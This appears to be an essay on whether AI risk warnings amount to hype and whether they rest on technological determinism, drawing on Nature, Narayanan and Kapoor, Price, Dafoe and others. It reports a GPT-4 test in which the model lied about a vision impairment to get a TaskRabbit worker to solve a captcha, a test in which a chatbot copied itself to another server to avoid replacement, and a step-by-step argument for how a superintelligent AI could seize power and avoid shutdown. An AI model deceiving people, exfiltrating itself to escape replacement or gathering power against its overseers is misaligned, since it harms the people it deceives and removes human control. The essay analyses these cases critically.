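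In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors compared the talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They said the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". It weakens those arguments, they reasoned, because governments that believe in such a machine will compete to have it first. They also objected that the doomsday story let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) complained that the editorial dismissed the risk "pretty summarily, without engagement".

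Alex Hanna, research director at Gebru's institute, and Bender made the fullest version of the case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argued that AI companies use research reports about imaginary scenarios to misdirect regulators, and cited as evidence the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden that summer, which they called toothless.

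Hanna and Bender also claimed that language models have no understanding and no ability to reason, and likened them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that answers questions at random. If that were true, every warning about powerful AI would be an exaggeration, and the charge of hype would be easy to prove. The claim became hard to defend in 2026, when models from two companies found new weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet.

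Another of their complaints has held up much better. OpenAI had said that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, and Hanna and Bender replied that nobody could test this because the company would not describe the data. Such a claim may still be true, but readers have to take the seller's word for it.

In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand and colleagues (2024) tried to explain how talk of extinction gained influence in governments and companies. They tested the argument against three conditions that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas set for honest discussion: that what people say is true, that they mean it, and that the norms they appeal to are right. They concluded that the argument has problems with all three, and that AI development could become a strategic game serving the economic interests of a few. Sincerity is the hardest condition to judge from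 outside, because executives would sign the same statement whether they feared extinction or were acting out of self-interest.

### Four ways a warning can help a seller

Critics tend to conflate four different mechanisms by which a warning could help the people who sell AI. Evidence against one may not count against the others.

One version of the charge is that people who warn about AI share a premise with those who sell it. Wink (2026), in *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the "current harms"*, summarizes Hanna and Bender's 2025 book *The AI Con* as arguing that boosters, who expect abundance, and doomers, who expect catastrophe, both rely on an enthusiasm about the technology that the facts do not support. Sharing a premise is only a fault if the premise goes beyond the evidence. Two neighbours can both expect a bridge to open next year, one pleased and the other dreading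 the traffic, without either of them hyping it.

Markelius, Wright and colleagues (2024) say in *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs* that even well-meant calls to slow AI down play a role in the hype. But they define hype as a worldwide fixation on AI, and set aside whether that fixation is out of proportion to what the technology can do. On this definition, almost any widely read article about AI adds to the hype, including theirs, even if AI deserves the attention.

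A warning can also give a seller's claim academic standing, which misleads people when the academic has no evidence of her own. Hanna and Bender describe how this might happen. Microsoft researchers publish a 155-page paper that reports "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and people who fear AI cite it as a reason to be afraid. If journalists then quote those people as independent experts, readers think they have two sources when they have one. An ethicist can avoid this fairly easily by saying where her premise comes from and who has checked it.

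The third mechanism is a signal to investors. In *The AI Mythos*, Naureckas (2026) jokes about companies that could destroy the world: "imagine what we can do for your hedge fund". Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports Bender's remark that companies use "AI" to mean a request for venture capital. Danger does not normally attract investors, but AI could be an exception because the same ability can be both the danger and the product. A program that finds flaws in software is useful to both banks and burglars, so a warning about burglars is also evidence to a bank that the program works. The mechanism applies only to warnings about what AI can do, because a warning that a program unfairly rejects Black applicants is evidence that it works badly. Experiments and market data are needed to establish whether the mechanism affects investment.

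Companies may also get to define the problem. *AI and the falling sky*, an article on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe), points to the conflict of interest when technology leaders also lead the public debate on ethics. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, describes this as lobbying and contrasts it with the tobacco industry's approach. In 1953, American tobacco executives decided to call for more research into the harms of smoking. AI executives, he says, instead talk about future harms so large that present ones seem small, and then present themselves as the only people able to control the technology. His evidence is mostly about timing. Official documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of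 AI. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

The timing could instead reflect how much AI improved between 2016 and 2023, and Kayser-Bril only guesses at what the executives intended. The AI Act doesn't fully fit his account either. The first draft, from 2021, required little more for emotion recognition than telling people about it. Lawmakers finished the Act after the year of doomsday talk, and by Sharma's account the final version banned emotion recognition at work and in schools, though with exemptions for the police. Campaigners against a present harm therefore won stricter rules than the first draft had proposed, though not everything they wanted.

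Still, this mechanism should worry defenders of anticipatory ethics most, because it works even when the warnings are accurate, while the other three amplify hype only if somebody exaggerates. Companies could say only true things about future AI and still decide which risks lawmakers hear about and who counts as an expert.

### Testing the charge on the companies' own warnings

If AI forecasts amplify hype, companies gain the most from warnings about their own products, so those warnings are the best place to look for exaggeration. The usual first example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Headlines turned this concern into a claim that the AI was too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of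 seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

GPT-2 fits the charge only loosely. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, though it set up a for-profit arm in March and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. It had described possible misuse, and journalists made most of the dramatic claims. The fears were premature for a model that wrote barely coherent essays. But OpenAI acted much as Collingridge advised, because it tried a cautious release that it could easily revise and then reported that little had gone wrong.

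The document that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 is a much better example of exaggeration. It included a story in which GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold this story on television and in the New York Times as proof that AI can manipulate people.

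Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares the transcripts of a GPT-4 test with the story that the model got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a captcha by claiming to have a vision impairment. Researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human and to use TaskRabbit. They gave it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and dealt with the worker on its behalf. When the model lost track of the task, they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas. OpenAI's published version left all this out. GPT-4 did invent the vision impairment, but readers came away believing that it had thought up the scheme as well.

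This kind of hype is hard to catch because nobody at OpenAI had to say anything false to create that impression. Harari apparently passed the story on in good faith, and he has far more credibility than a company brochure. A warning like his can give a seller academic standing when the person giving it has not checked the original.

But Quanta Magazine then calls such stories "marketing copy" and goes too far in concluding that there is no reason to fear an AI that wants to survive, unless people tell it to. In another test, researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, and it copied itself to a different server to avoid replacement. The instruction explains the chatbot's behaviour, but customers also give AI systems goals, and some will word them carelessly. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who is sceptical about machines with desires, says in the Quanta essay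 that a system with access to somebody's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it is only playing a role.

The argument returned in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos, to the public because it was too dangerous. Brian Phillips of the Ringer, whom Naureckas quotes, wrote that the industry had "pulled" this move before, and that the head of Ford does not give alarming speeches about a new pickup truck. By November Anthropic had released a model called Claude Mythos 5.2, so its refusal to release its powerful models, like the earlier withholding of GPT-2, proved temporary. A temporary refusal could be a publicity stunt or a way to gain time to prepare, and hardly anyone outside the company can tell which while the model is withheld. Withholding a product also costs money, which makes it somewhat more believable than a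 speech.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling" and wants them to stop. He asks the companies to behave like normal consumer businesses that explain what their tools are good for and promise not to cause existential damage. This would be sensible if the companies did not believe their own warnings, but if they do, Newport is asking them to keep quiet about a danger they think is real. Kayser-Bril's example of tobacco executives shows what is wrong with that.

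#### What Anthropic told its investors

If companies use talk of catastrophe to attract investors, it should appear in the documents that investors read. In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, which an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so it is a better guide than a keynote speech to what a company will stand behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly. He thought the company wanted to sound as normal as possible and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies warn of catastrophe to attract investors.

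However, Anthropic spoke openly about what its AI would do. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. In early November it amended the filing to say that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. On November 10 a second amendment said that the company had met it. Anthropic reached this judgement from its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not from anything its current models had done. The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document saying that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single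 model and the other is about where the research is going.

So a forecast about powerful AI, written as a safety warning, now appears in a document for prospective investors, which is a strong example of what critics object to. Yang (2026) covered the first amendment in a Chinese news report, *Anthropic: May Soon Reach the Threshold for AI Significantly Accelerating R&D*. Yang noted that the disclosure supports the company's claim to a technical lead, but is also a warning to investors that new safety limits might slow its business. Anthropic added that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight.

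An outside assessment helps show whether this is hype. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which would be an unlikely mistake for a company using its safety documents to exaggerate its progress.

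A cynic could reply that Anthropic talks up its progress to investors, who will pay for it, and plays it down in risk reports, where admitting it might bring new obligations. That also fits the facts, but it would mean that Anthropic, like ordinary companies, praises its product and says less about the dangers, which contradicts the theory that it sells by frightening people. Readers also can't repeat METR's check, though they can trust its summary, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

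### True claims that also sell

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they named no algorithms and published no methods. The statement was also a powerful advertisement, because the companies were in effect announcing that models nobody else could use had found weaknesses that generations of professional codebreakers had missed.

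Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, The Record reported that month. The companies were also fairly restrained, saying that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027, which is some evidence that they meant what they said.

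The announcement surely helps to sell AI, but it is not hype, because it does not go beyond the evidence. A warning can advertise the seller's product and still be worth acting on. Critics who treat the benefit to the seller as enough to discredit a warning would have to discredit this one too, and people who took their advice might be slow to replace cryptography that is no longer safe. The companies profit from both the cryptography statement and the captcha story, but somebody outside the companies confirmed the first, while the transcripts of the second show that OpenAI left out what its readers most needed to know.

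The cryptography case does not resolve the worry about who defines the problem. Two companies knew about a weakness in the internet before almost anyone else, and they chose whom to tell and when. They seem to have chosen responsibly, but even a reader who accepts their whole statement can object to an arrangement in which the public learns about such weaknesses from the companies' press offices.

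Some defenders of forecasting go further and argue that an accurate description of something extraordinary will sound like hype. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) illustrates why. A mid-career manager uses AI to search the web and improve her emails, and finds it useful but doesn't understand the excitement. An Anthropic employee spends all day with rapidly improving models, some weeks away from release, and talks to colleagues in the evening about whether such systems will cure cancer or destroy humankind. To the employee, this is "a clear reality, not hype". Even if both accurately describe what they have seen, the employee's account will sound like hype to the manager.

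The reply is correct, but it doesn't help anybody decide a particular case, because exaggerations sound hyperbolic too. Its defenders should also admit that people who spend their days and evenings with colleagues who share their view can talk each other into things, however much they know about unreleased models. The reply does show that tone is poor evidence of whether a forecast is hype. An ethicist who wants to know has to look at what supports the forecast, as Nordmann wanted someone to do for every technological promise.

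Events in September 2026 also suggest that alarm is a risky way to sell AI. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, quit and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His warnings drew 142 million views on X. Within two days, senators and representatives of both parties were calling for new rules. Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening a briefing for his colleagues. Even Ted Cruz, who is best known in this debate for wanting to beat China, said guardrails were needed. Axios describes the companies as "in full panic" about public opinion. Perhaps they thought in 2023 that frightening people was good for business, but it would be strange if they still thought so.

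### The reply to Nature

The philosopher Huw Price answered the Nature editorial twice, first with Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the machines* (2023) and then more fully in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The second title is his proposed slogan for a principle of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Roache had used similar reasoning against Nordmann. Price also argues that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. A criminal court puts the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. An emergency room does the reverse, treating many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack to avoid missing someone who is. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be worse than either mistake, so he thinks people who want to set the risk aside need a very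 strong case, and he doubts that Nature's editors had one.

Price uses commercial flying to suggest a limit on the risk we should accept from AI. Airlines operate about 100,000 commercial flights a day. If about three a year have serious accidents, the risk is very roughly one in 10 million per flight. Price suggests this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of AI wiping out the species. Even at that limit, the expected toll among eight billion people would be 800 deaths. The comparison is loose because airlines learned from millions of flights, while an extinction can't be repeated. But a critic would need to be extremely confident to put the risk below that limit, and many leading AI scientists put it far above.

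Philosophers call it Pascal's mugging when people abuse such reasoning by inventing a large enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general but thinks it irrelevant here, because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are not tiny.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, argued for hours that the rubber seals would be too cold to work. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. NASA's managers had been aiming for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers about the actual risk, they put it at about one in 100.

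Price concludes from this that people with interests at stake will attack the motives of whoever brings bad news, and that good institutions filter out such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. He counts Nature's remark about the sleight of hand as one of these attacks.

Price's reply is weakest here, because the charge of hype is that motives do bear on credibility. Boisjoly's warning was inconvenient for his employer, which made it easier to believe. An AI executive who warns that his product may be overwhelmingly powerful could be helping his employer, and listeners are entitled to take that into account. They should give more weight to people who gain nothing by the warning. Price names Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the suspicion about executives applies to him only if he relies on their word. An employee who resigns to speak, as Coxon did,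 is closer to Boisjoly than to the head of his company.

Price also answers only part of what Nature's editors said. He gives good reasons for taking the risk seriously, but a warning that deserves to be taken seriously can still help companies raise money or keep other people out of the discussion. He does respond to the concern about exclusion, by proposing to include more people. He wants researchers on present and future risks to work together, since decisions made now may limit the choices people have later, and he calls the split between the two camps "a wholly unnecessary distraction". Nature's editors had also asked for a wider range of people in the discussion, including the communities that AI has already harmed.

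## The charge of technological determinism

The charge of technological determinism concerns how ethicists reason about what AI will do to society. That reasoning can be bad even if they rely only on well-supported warnings from people with nothing to sell. Critics use the term for at least three claims, some of them much easier to defend than others.

### Three claims with one name

This objection to anticipatory ethics targets the strict claim that a technology's internal properties are enough to predict its social outcomes. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Lazar calls it the most compelling epistemic objection.

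Another claim is that nobody can stop a technology's development. An executive who says that AI is coming whether people like it or not makes this claim. Historians who name whole revolutions after farming or industry come closer to saying that technology is the main cause of social change.

People can hold any of these claims without the others. A historian may think that printing changed Europe more than any king did, but also that its effects depended on censors, churches and the price of paper. An investor may be certain that companies will build human-level AI and have no idea what people will do with it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict the end of humanity from the properties of superintelligent AI. But they wrote the book to persuade people to stop developing it, so they must think stopping is possible. If a treaty did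 stop development, they could still be right about what would have happened without one.

Hardly anyone accepts being called a technological determinist. Allan Dafoe, who directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed the label's history in a February 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. In the 1960s and 1970s, writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul described technology almost as a force with a will of its own. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied how particular machines were developed. They found that the people involved had competing visions and often pursued ideas that failed, and that nobody had known in advance what a bicycle would look like. Dafoe began a PhD at Cornell hoping to explain the large patterns in the history of technology, but people in his department told him that this was determinism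 and that nobody serious believed it. He thinks the constructivists' methods suited the small questions they asked, but that they were wrong to dismiss the large ones.

Some critics now complain that people who talk about human-level AI as certain to arrive deprive citizens of the chance to imagine alternatives. Nordmann's complaint about foreshortening was similar. This is a fair objection to a lot of what people say about AI, but because it concerns inevitability, it does not apply to an ethicist who discusses only what would happen if such AI arrived. She can still be a determinist about the consequences she predicts.

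### Institutions, users and rules

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power depend on the same physics, but nobody could have predicted from that physics how differently they would develop. Governments raced to build weapons but not power stations, and in many countries a public backlash held the nuclear power industry back. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the difference by where the harm from an accident falls. A leaking power station harms the people who live near it, and they can object to the next one.

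A technology can also have a large effect without the ability that people attribute to it. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, thought that language models' proven abilities did not support the forecast that they would soon replace human writers, but that this was "entirely possible due to financial power structures". A studio that can save money by using worse scripts may replace its writers with software that writes badly. The threat of replacement was already a central issue in the Hollywood writers' strike. Anyone who studied only the software, whether to forecast its effects or to reassure the writers, would have missed the financial motive.

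Users also make a technology's effects harder to predict. Companies offered chatbots as assistants, and many people befriended them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note that AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users, surprised most observers. They reject determinism because they think the social effects of powerful technologies come from complicated interactions with people, which makes those effects hard to predict from the logic of the technology alone.

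Lawmakers and regulators can change the outcome too. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. They have done much less about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this is partly because it is very hard to show that a news feed caused a particular harm, whereas it is easy to blame a carmaker for a car crash. The properties of a technology therefore influence how people regulate it, but determinists are wrong to treat them as the only influence.

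### Winner's bridges and bombs

Critics of determinism often cite the political theorist Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), and Lazar cites it for the point that a technology's effects depend on the setting as well as the device. Winner rejected the idea that technology develops by its own logic and then shapes society without any other influence. But much of his essay argues against the opposite view, that only the social forces behind a machine matter.

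Winner's best-known example is the planner Robert Moses. He wrote that Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses and the poor and Black New Yorkers who would have taken them to the beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later pointed out that the parkways were closed to buses anyway, and Dafoe describes the story as alleged. In a less famous example of Winner's from the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick installed moulding machines in his Chicago factory that made worse castings at a higher cost than his skilled workers did. He gave the machines up after three years, by which time they had helped him destroy the workers' union. Neither story is determinist, because in both a person uses a design to get his way.

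Winner went further and argued that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, particular political arrangements. His clearest case was the atom bomb, which is so lethal that any state with one must keep it under a centralised, hierarchical chain of command. He made only the weaker claim that solar power is more compatible with a decentralised society than coal or nuclear power is.

If Winner is right, someone who knows only what an atom bomb does can predict something about the state that owns it, though not whether that state will be a democracy, how many bombs it will build or whether it will use them. Similarly, an ethicist might say that training the largest AI models takes enormous data centres and therefore favours big companies and governments, without claiming to know what life under them would be like. Lazar bases his defence of anticipatory ethics on tendencies like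 these, which he calls affordances.

### Enchanted determinism

In 2020 Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford described a kind of determinism specific to machine learning, which they called "enchanted determinism". This kind of talk presents AI systems as magical, because nobody can fully explain how they work, and as certain, because they supposedly detect patterns that reveal who people are and what they will do. Thais borrows their phrase "epistemological flattening" for reducing a complicated social situation to a few sharp signals and leaving out the uncertainty that a social scientist would report. Her examples of the magical language include researchers' claim that a program for playing Go worked "without human knowledge", although people who understood the game had built it.

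Campolo and Crawford worried that if a system is treated as both beyond understanding and always right, nobody has to answer for what it decides about a prisoner or a patient. An ordinary explanation of how the system works can correct that impression. The software company Epic offered hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the program seemed highly accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to base its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis.

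This determinism is about the people a system judges, so it differs from the kind in the main charge. But forecasters can also combine mystery and certainty, by saying that nobody understands these systems and then describing exactly what the systems will do to the world. If nobody understands a system, people should be less confident in all forecasts about it, including the forecast that it will be harmless.

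### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" is the fullest current alternative to a determinist view of AI. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they expect its effects to reach society gradually, over decades, as those of earlier tools did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal in which law professors recommend one another's work, predicted that the label would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan and Kapoor later admitted that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had got their point across.

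They divide a technology's path from laboratory to society into four steps. Invention is the development of new methods, such as a better language model. Innovation is turning those methods into products, such as a research tool for lawyers. Adoption is one law firm's decision to use the tool. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and the firms, the courts and perhaps the law itself adapt. Most of the benefits and harms come late in this process, so a sudden improvement in models need not cause a sudden change in society.

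The invention of methods is also limited, because researchers crowd around popular ideas. They neglected neural networks for decades, for example. But this limit matters least to Narayanan and Kapoor, who say their argument would hold no matter how much people sped up invention.

Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious harm and nobody can simulate the task. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which provided better data, but this took more than two decades because each round put people at risk. Much of the knowledge a company relies on is also unwritten and held only by its employees, so a developer may have to start learning again at each company.

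Adoption lags for similar reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Even where errors do little harm, people who have a tool may not use it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The figures are surely higher now, but there is still a difference between trying a tool and working with it.

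Their example of diffusion is electricity, whose productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Lazar doubts that AI will be this slow everywhere. Companies that build or finance the most advanced AI already run the software that every part of the economy uses, so they can deliver a new model to billions of people with an update. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this and replied that making a model available does not mean people are using it, since they still have to change their habits and learn to avoid the risks. Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype", seems to agree with them about the present, telling a meeting of historians in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*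 (2026) that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". However, a factory owner in 1900 had to rebuild the factory to benefit from electricity, while an AI agent that can operate a computer could use the programs and forms an office already has. The history of electricity is good evidence that effects can lag far behind an invention, but weaker evidence of how long the lag will be for AI.

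#### The replies, and what changed in 2026

The best-known opponents of this view belong to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". They expect AI to begin improving itself some time in the next 2 to 10 years, and the resulting models to overcome whatever obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor think they can't. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies.

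The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the debate comes down to whether AI can acquire the full range of human abilities. If it can, theahura argues, it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left for people. Theahura adds that the burden of proof has moved to those who say there is something AI cannot do. The claim about jobs is determinist because it infers what will happen in the labour market from AI's abilities alone. Even if theahura is right about those abilities, people might keep jobs that AI could do better because the law requires a human signature, or because customers want a human priest or nurse.

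Self-improvement is the stronger challenge, and Narayanan and Kapoor's position on it has shifted. In September 2025 they held that their framework applied even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power are external and AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example. He added that he was not very worried about it, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. The exception is still a substantial concession, because his opponents expect such a discontinuity.

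In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement. They see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its progress on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This is consistent with METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, because that estimate concerned well-specified tasks. Neither finding settles whether a jump is coming.

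In the same essay, Kapoor and colleagues find determinism on both sides of the dispute over AI. Many chief executives of AI companies predict that superintelligence will remove the obstacles to change, for example by compressing a century of progress into a few years. Some of the industry's fiercest critics agree, and therefore put all their effort into slowing the technology down. The essay also describes the opposite mistake of treating institutions as fixed. For example, someone may respond to the claim that AI will cure nearly all diseases by pointing out that clinical trials take years, but people wrote the rules for those trials and could change them.

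Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whatever happens. The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) responds to a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects have been normal so far but thinks the risks from cyberattacks and biology justify restrictions on what companies may release. Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its objection that extraordinary measures "restrict activity based on anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones". Narayanan and Kapoor had praised anticipatory AI ethics by name a year earlier. The two positions are compatible, because a government can prepare for a harm without banning anything. But a government that waits for harm to be demonstrated can learn from a stolen password or even a small epidemic, but not from human extinction.

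### How competition makes outcomes predictable

The historian Lynn White wrote that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to enter. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he agrees, but that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology at first. But if one of them uses it and gains an advantage, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

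He published this account in 2015 under the name "military–economic adaptationism". It explains how a technology's effects can be predictable even though the technology itself does not determine them. For example, the evidence suggests that the typical person's health got worse when people took up farming, which no group can have wanted. But farmland feeds more people than the same area of forest, so a band that kept hunting and gathering could soon be far outnumbered by neighbours who farmed.

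According to Dafoe, determinists and constructivists can both be right, depending on the scale. In one factory over a few years, individuals and their ideas have a great deal of influence. Over centuries and among many rival states, groups that make uncompetitive choices tend to disappear, which leaves a pattern that nobody chose. Some forecasts about AI are at the larger scale. For example, the prediction that armies will hand over more decisions to machines because slower armies will lose is based on rivalry as much as on the machines themselves.

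Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people have stopped such races before. American meatpackers, steamboat owners and clothing manufacturers once competed by neglecting safety, and each race ended when regulators made companies bear the cost of accidents. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and did better than its more aggressive rivals. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety.

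In each of these examples, a government could make rules for all the competitors. Competing states have no government above them, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. This is reasonable for an essay, but it leaves out the setting where Dafoe's mechanism should be strongest. Even there, determined governments have sometimes agreed to limit arms, so competition can make an outcome likely without making it certain.

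Competitive pressure is also a convenient excuse. A company that says "we have to build it because our rivals will" is under real pressure, but it puts the same pressure on its rivals. Dafoe was working for one of the leading AI companies when he gave the interview. He answers the general worry by saying that people who want to shape history need to know where their efforts will have a lasting effect and where the system will counteract them. On his account, restraint by a single company may change little, but a rule that binds all of them could change a lot.

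### The argument that superintelligence would end human life

Lazar calls much of the theory of existential risk from AI "explicitly deterministic". He says some theorists think a superintelligent AI will end human life unless some profound discovery comes first, and that they can know this without knowing anything about the world the AI enters.

1. Somebody builds an AI that is far more capable than people at planning, research and persuasion. This depends on the methods, and also on whether companies and governments go on paying for them.
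2. The AI pursues goals over long periods, and they are not the goals its makers intended. This is mostly about the system, though its makers decide how hard to test it.
3. Whatever its goals are, it can achieve them better if it has more power and nobody can switch it off. This is about the system.
4. People give it access to money, computers and other people, or fail to keep it out. This is about society.
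5. Nobody manages to stop it when it starts to take control. This is about both, because it depends on the AI's abilities and on everybody else's defences.
6. It then kills everyone, deliberately or as a side effect. This is mostly about the system.

In the determinist version, the premises about access and about stopping the AI need no evidence of their own, because the AI is so capable that it will get whatever access it needs, regardless of what people decide. This reasoning is not absurd. An astronomer can predict that an asteroid ten kilometres wide would devastate the Earth without studying human societies, because the impact would release so much energy that the differences between them would not matter. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of superintelligence. They leave society out because they have concluded that it would make no difference, so only pointing out the omission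 does not refute them.

Unlike an asteroid, the AI would need people to build it, run it on their machines and connect it to other systems, and they would probably see weaker versions misbehave first. Anyone who holds the determinist version therefore has to show that the AI would be overwhelmingly capable before anyone had a good chance to interfere. This depends on how fast AI improves and on how companies test and release it, and the latter is a question about institutions.

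Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the argument here. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world, and they think people can prevent very capable systems from gaining much power. For example, if someone told a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it stole them, its makers would switch it off and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system that takes orders too literally would fail early.

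One reply is that a capable system might behave well in the small tests because it identifies them as tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as "a mere engineering problem" and say better AI will also help people detect it. They may be right, but engineers do not always solve their problems before a product goes on sale, and a company that expects a rival to release first has less time to try.

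#### Stating it as a probability

A defender of the argument can avoid determinism by giving each uncertain step a probability, including the steps that depend on society. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that somebody builds such an AI this century and, if they do, a 30% chance that its goals are dangerously wrong. If its goals are wrong, there is an 80% chance that a company that has the AI holds it back from wide use until it finds the fault. If the AI does get wide access, there is a 40% chance that nobody can stop it, and in that case a 50% chance that it kills everyone. With only one company, the probability of extinction is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

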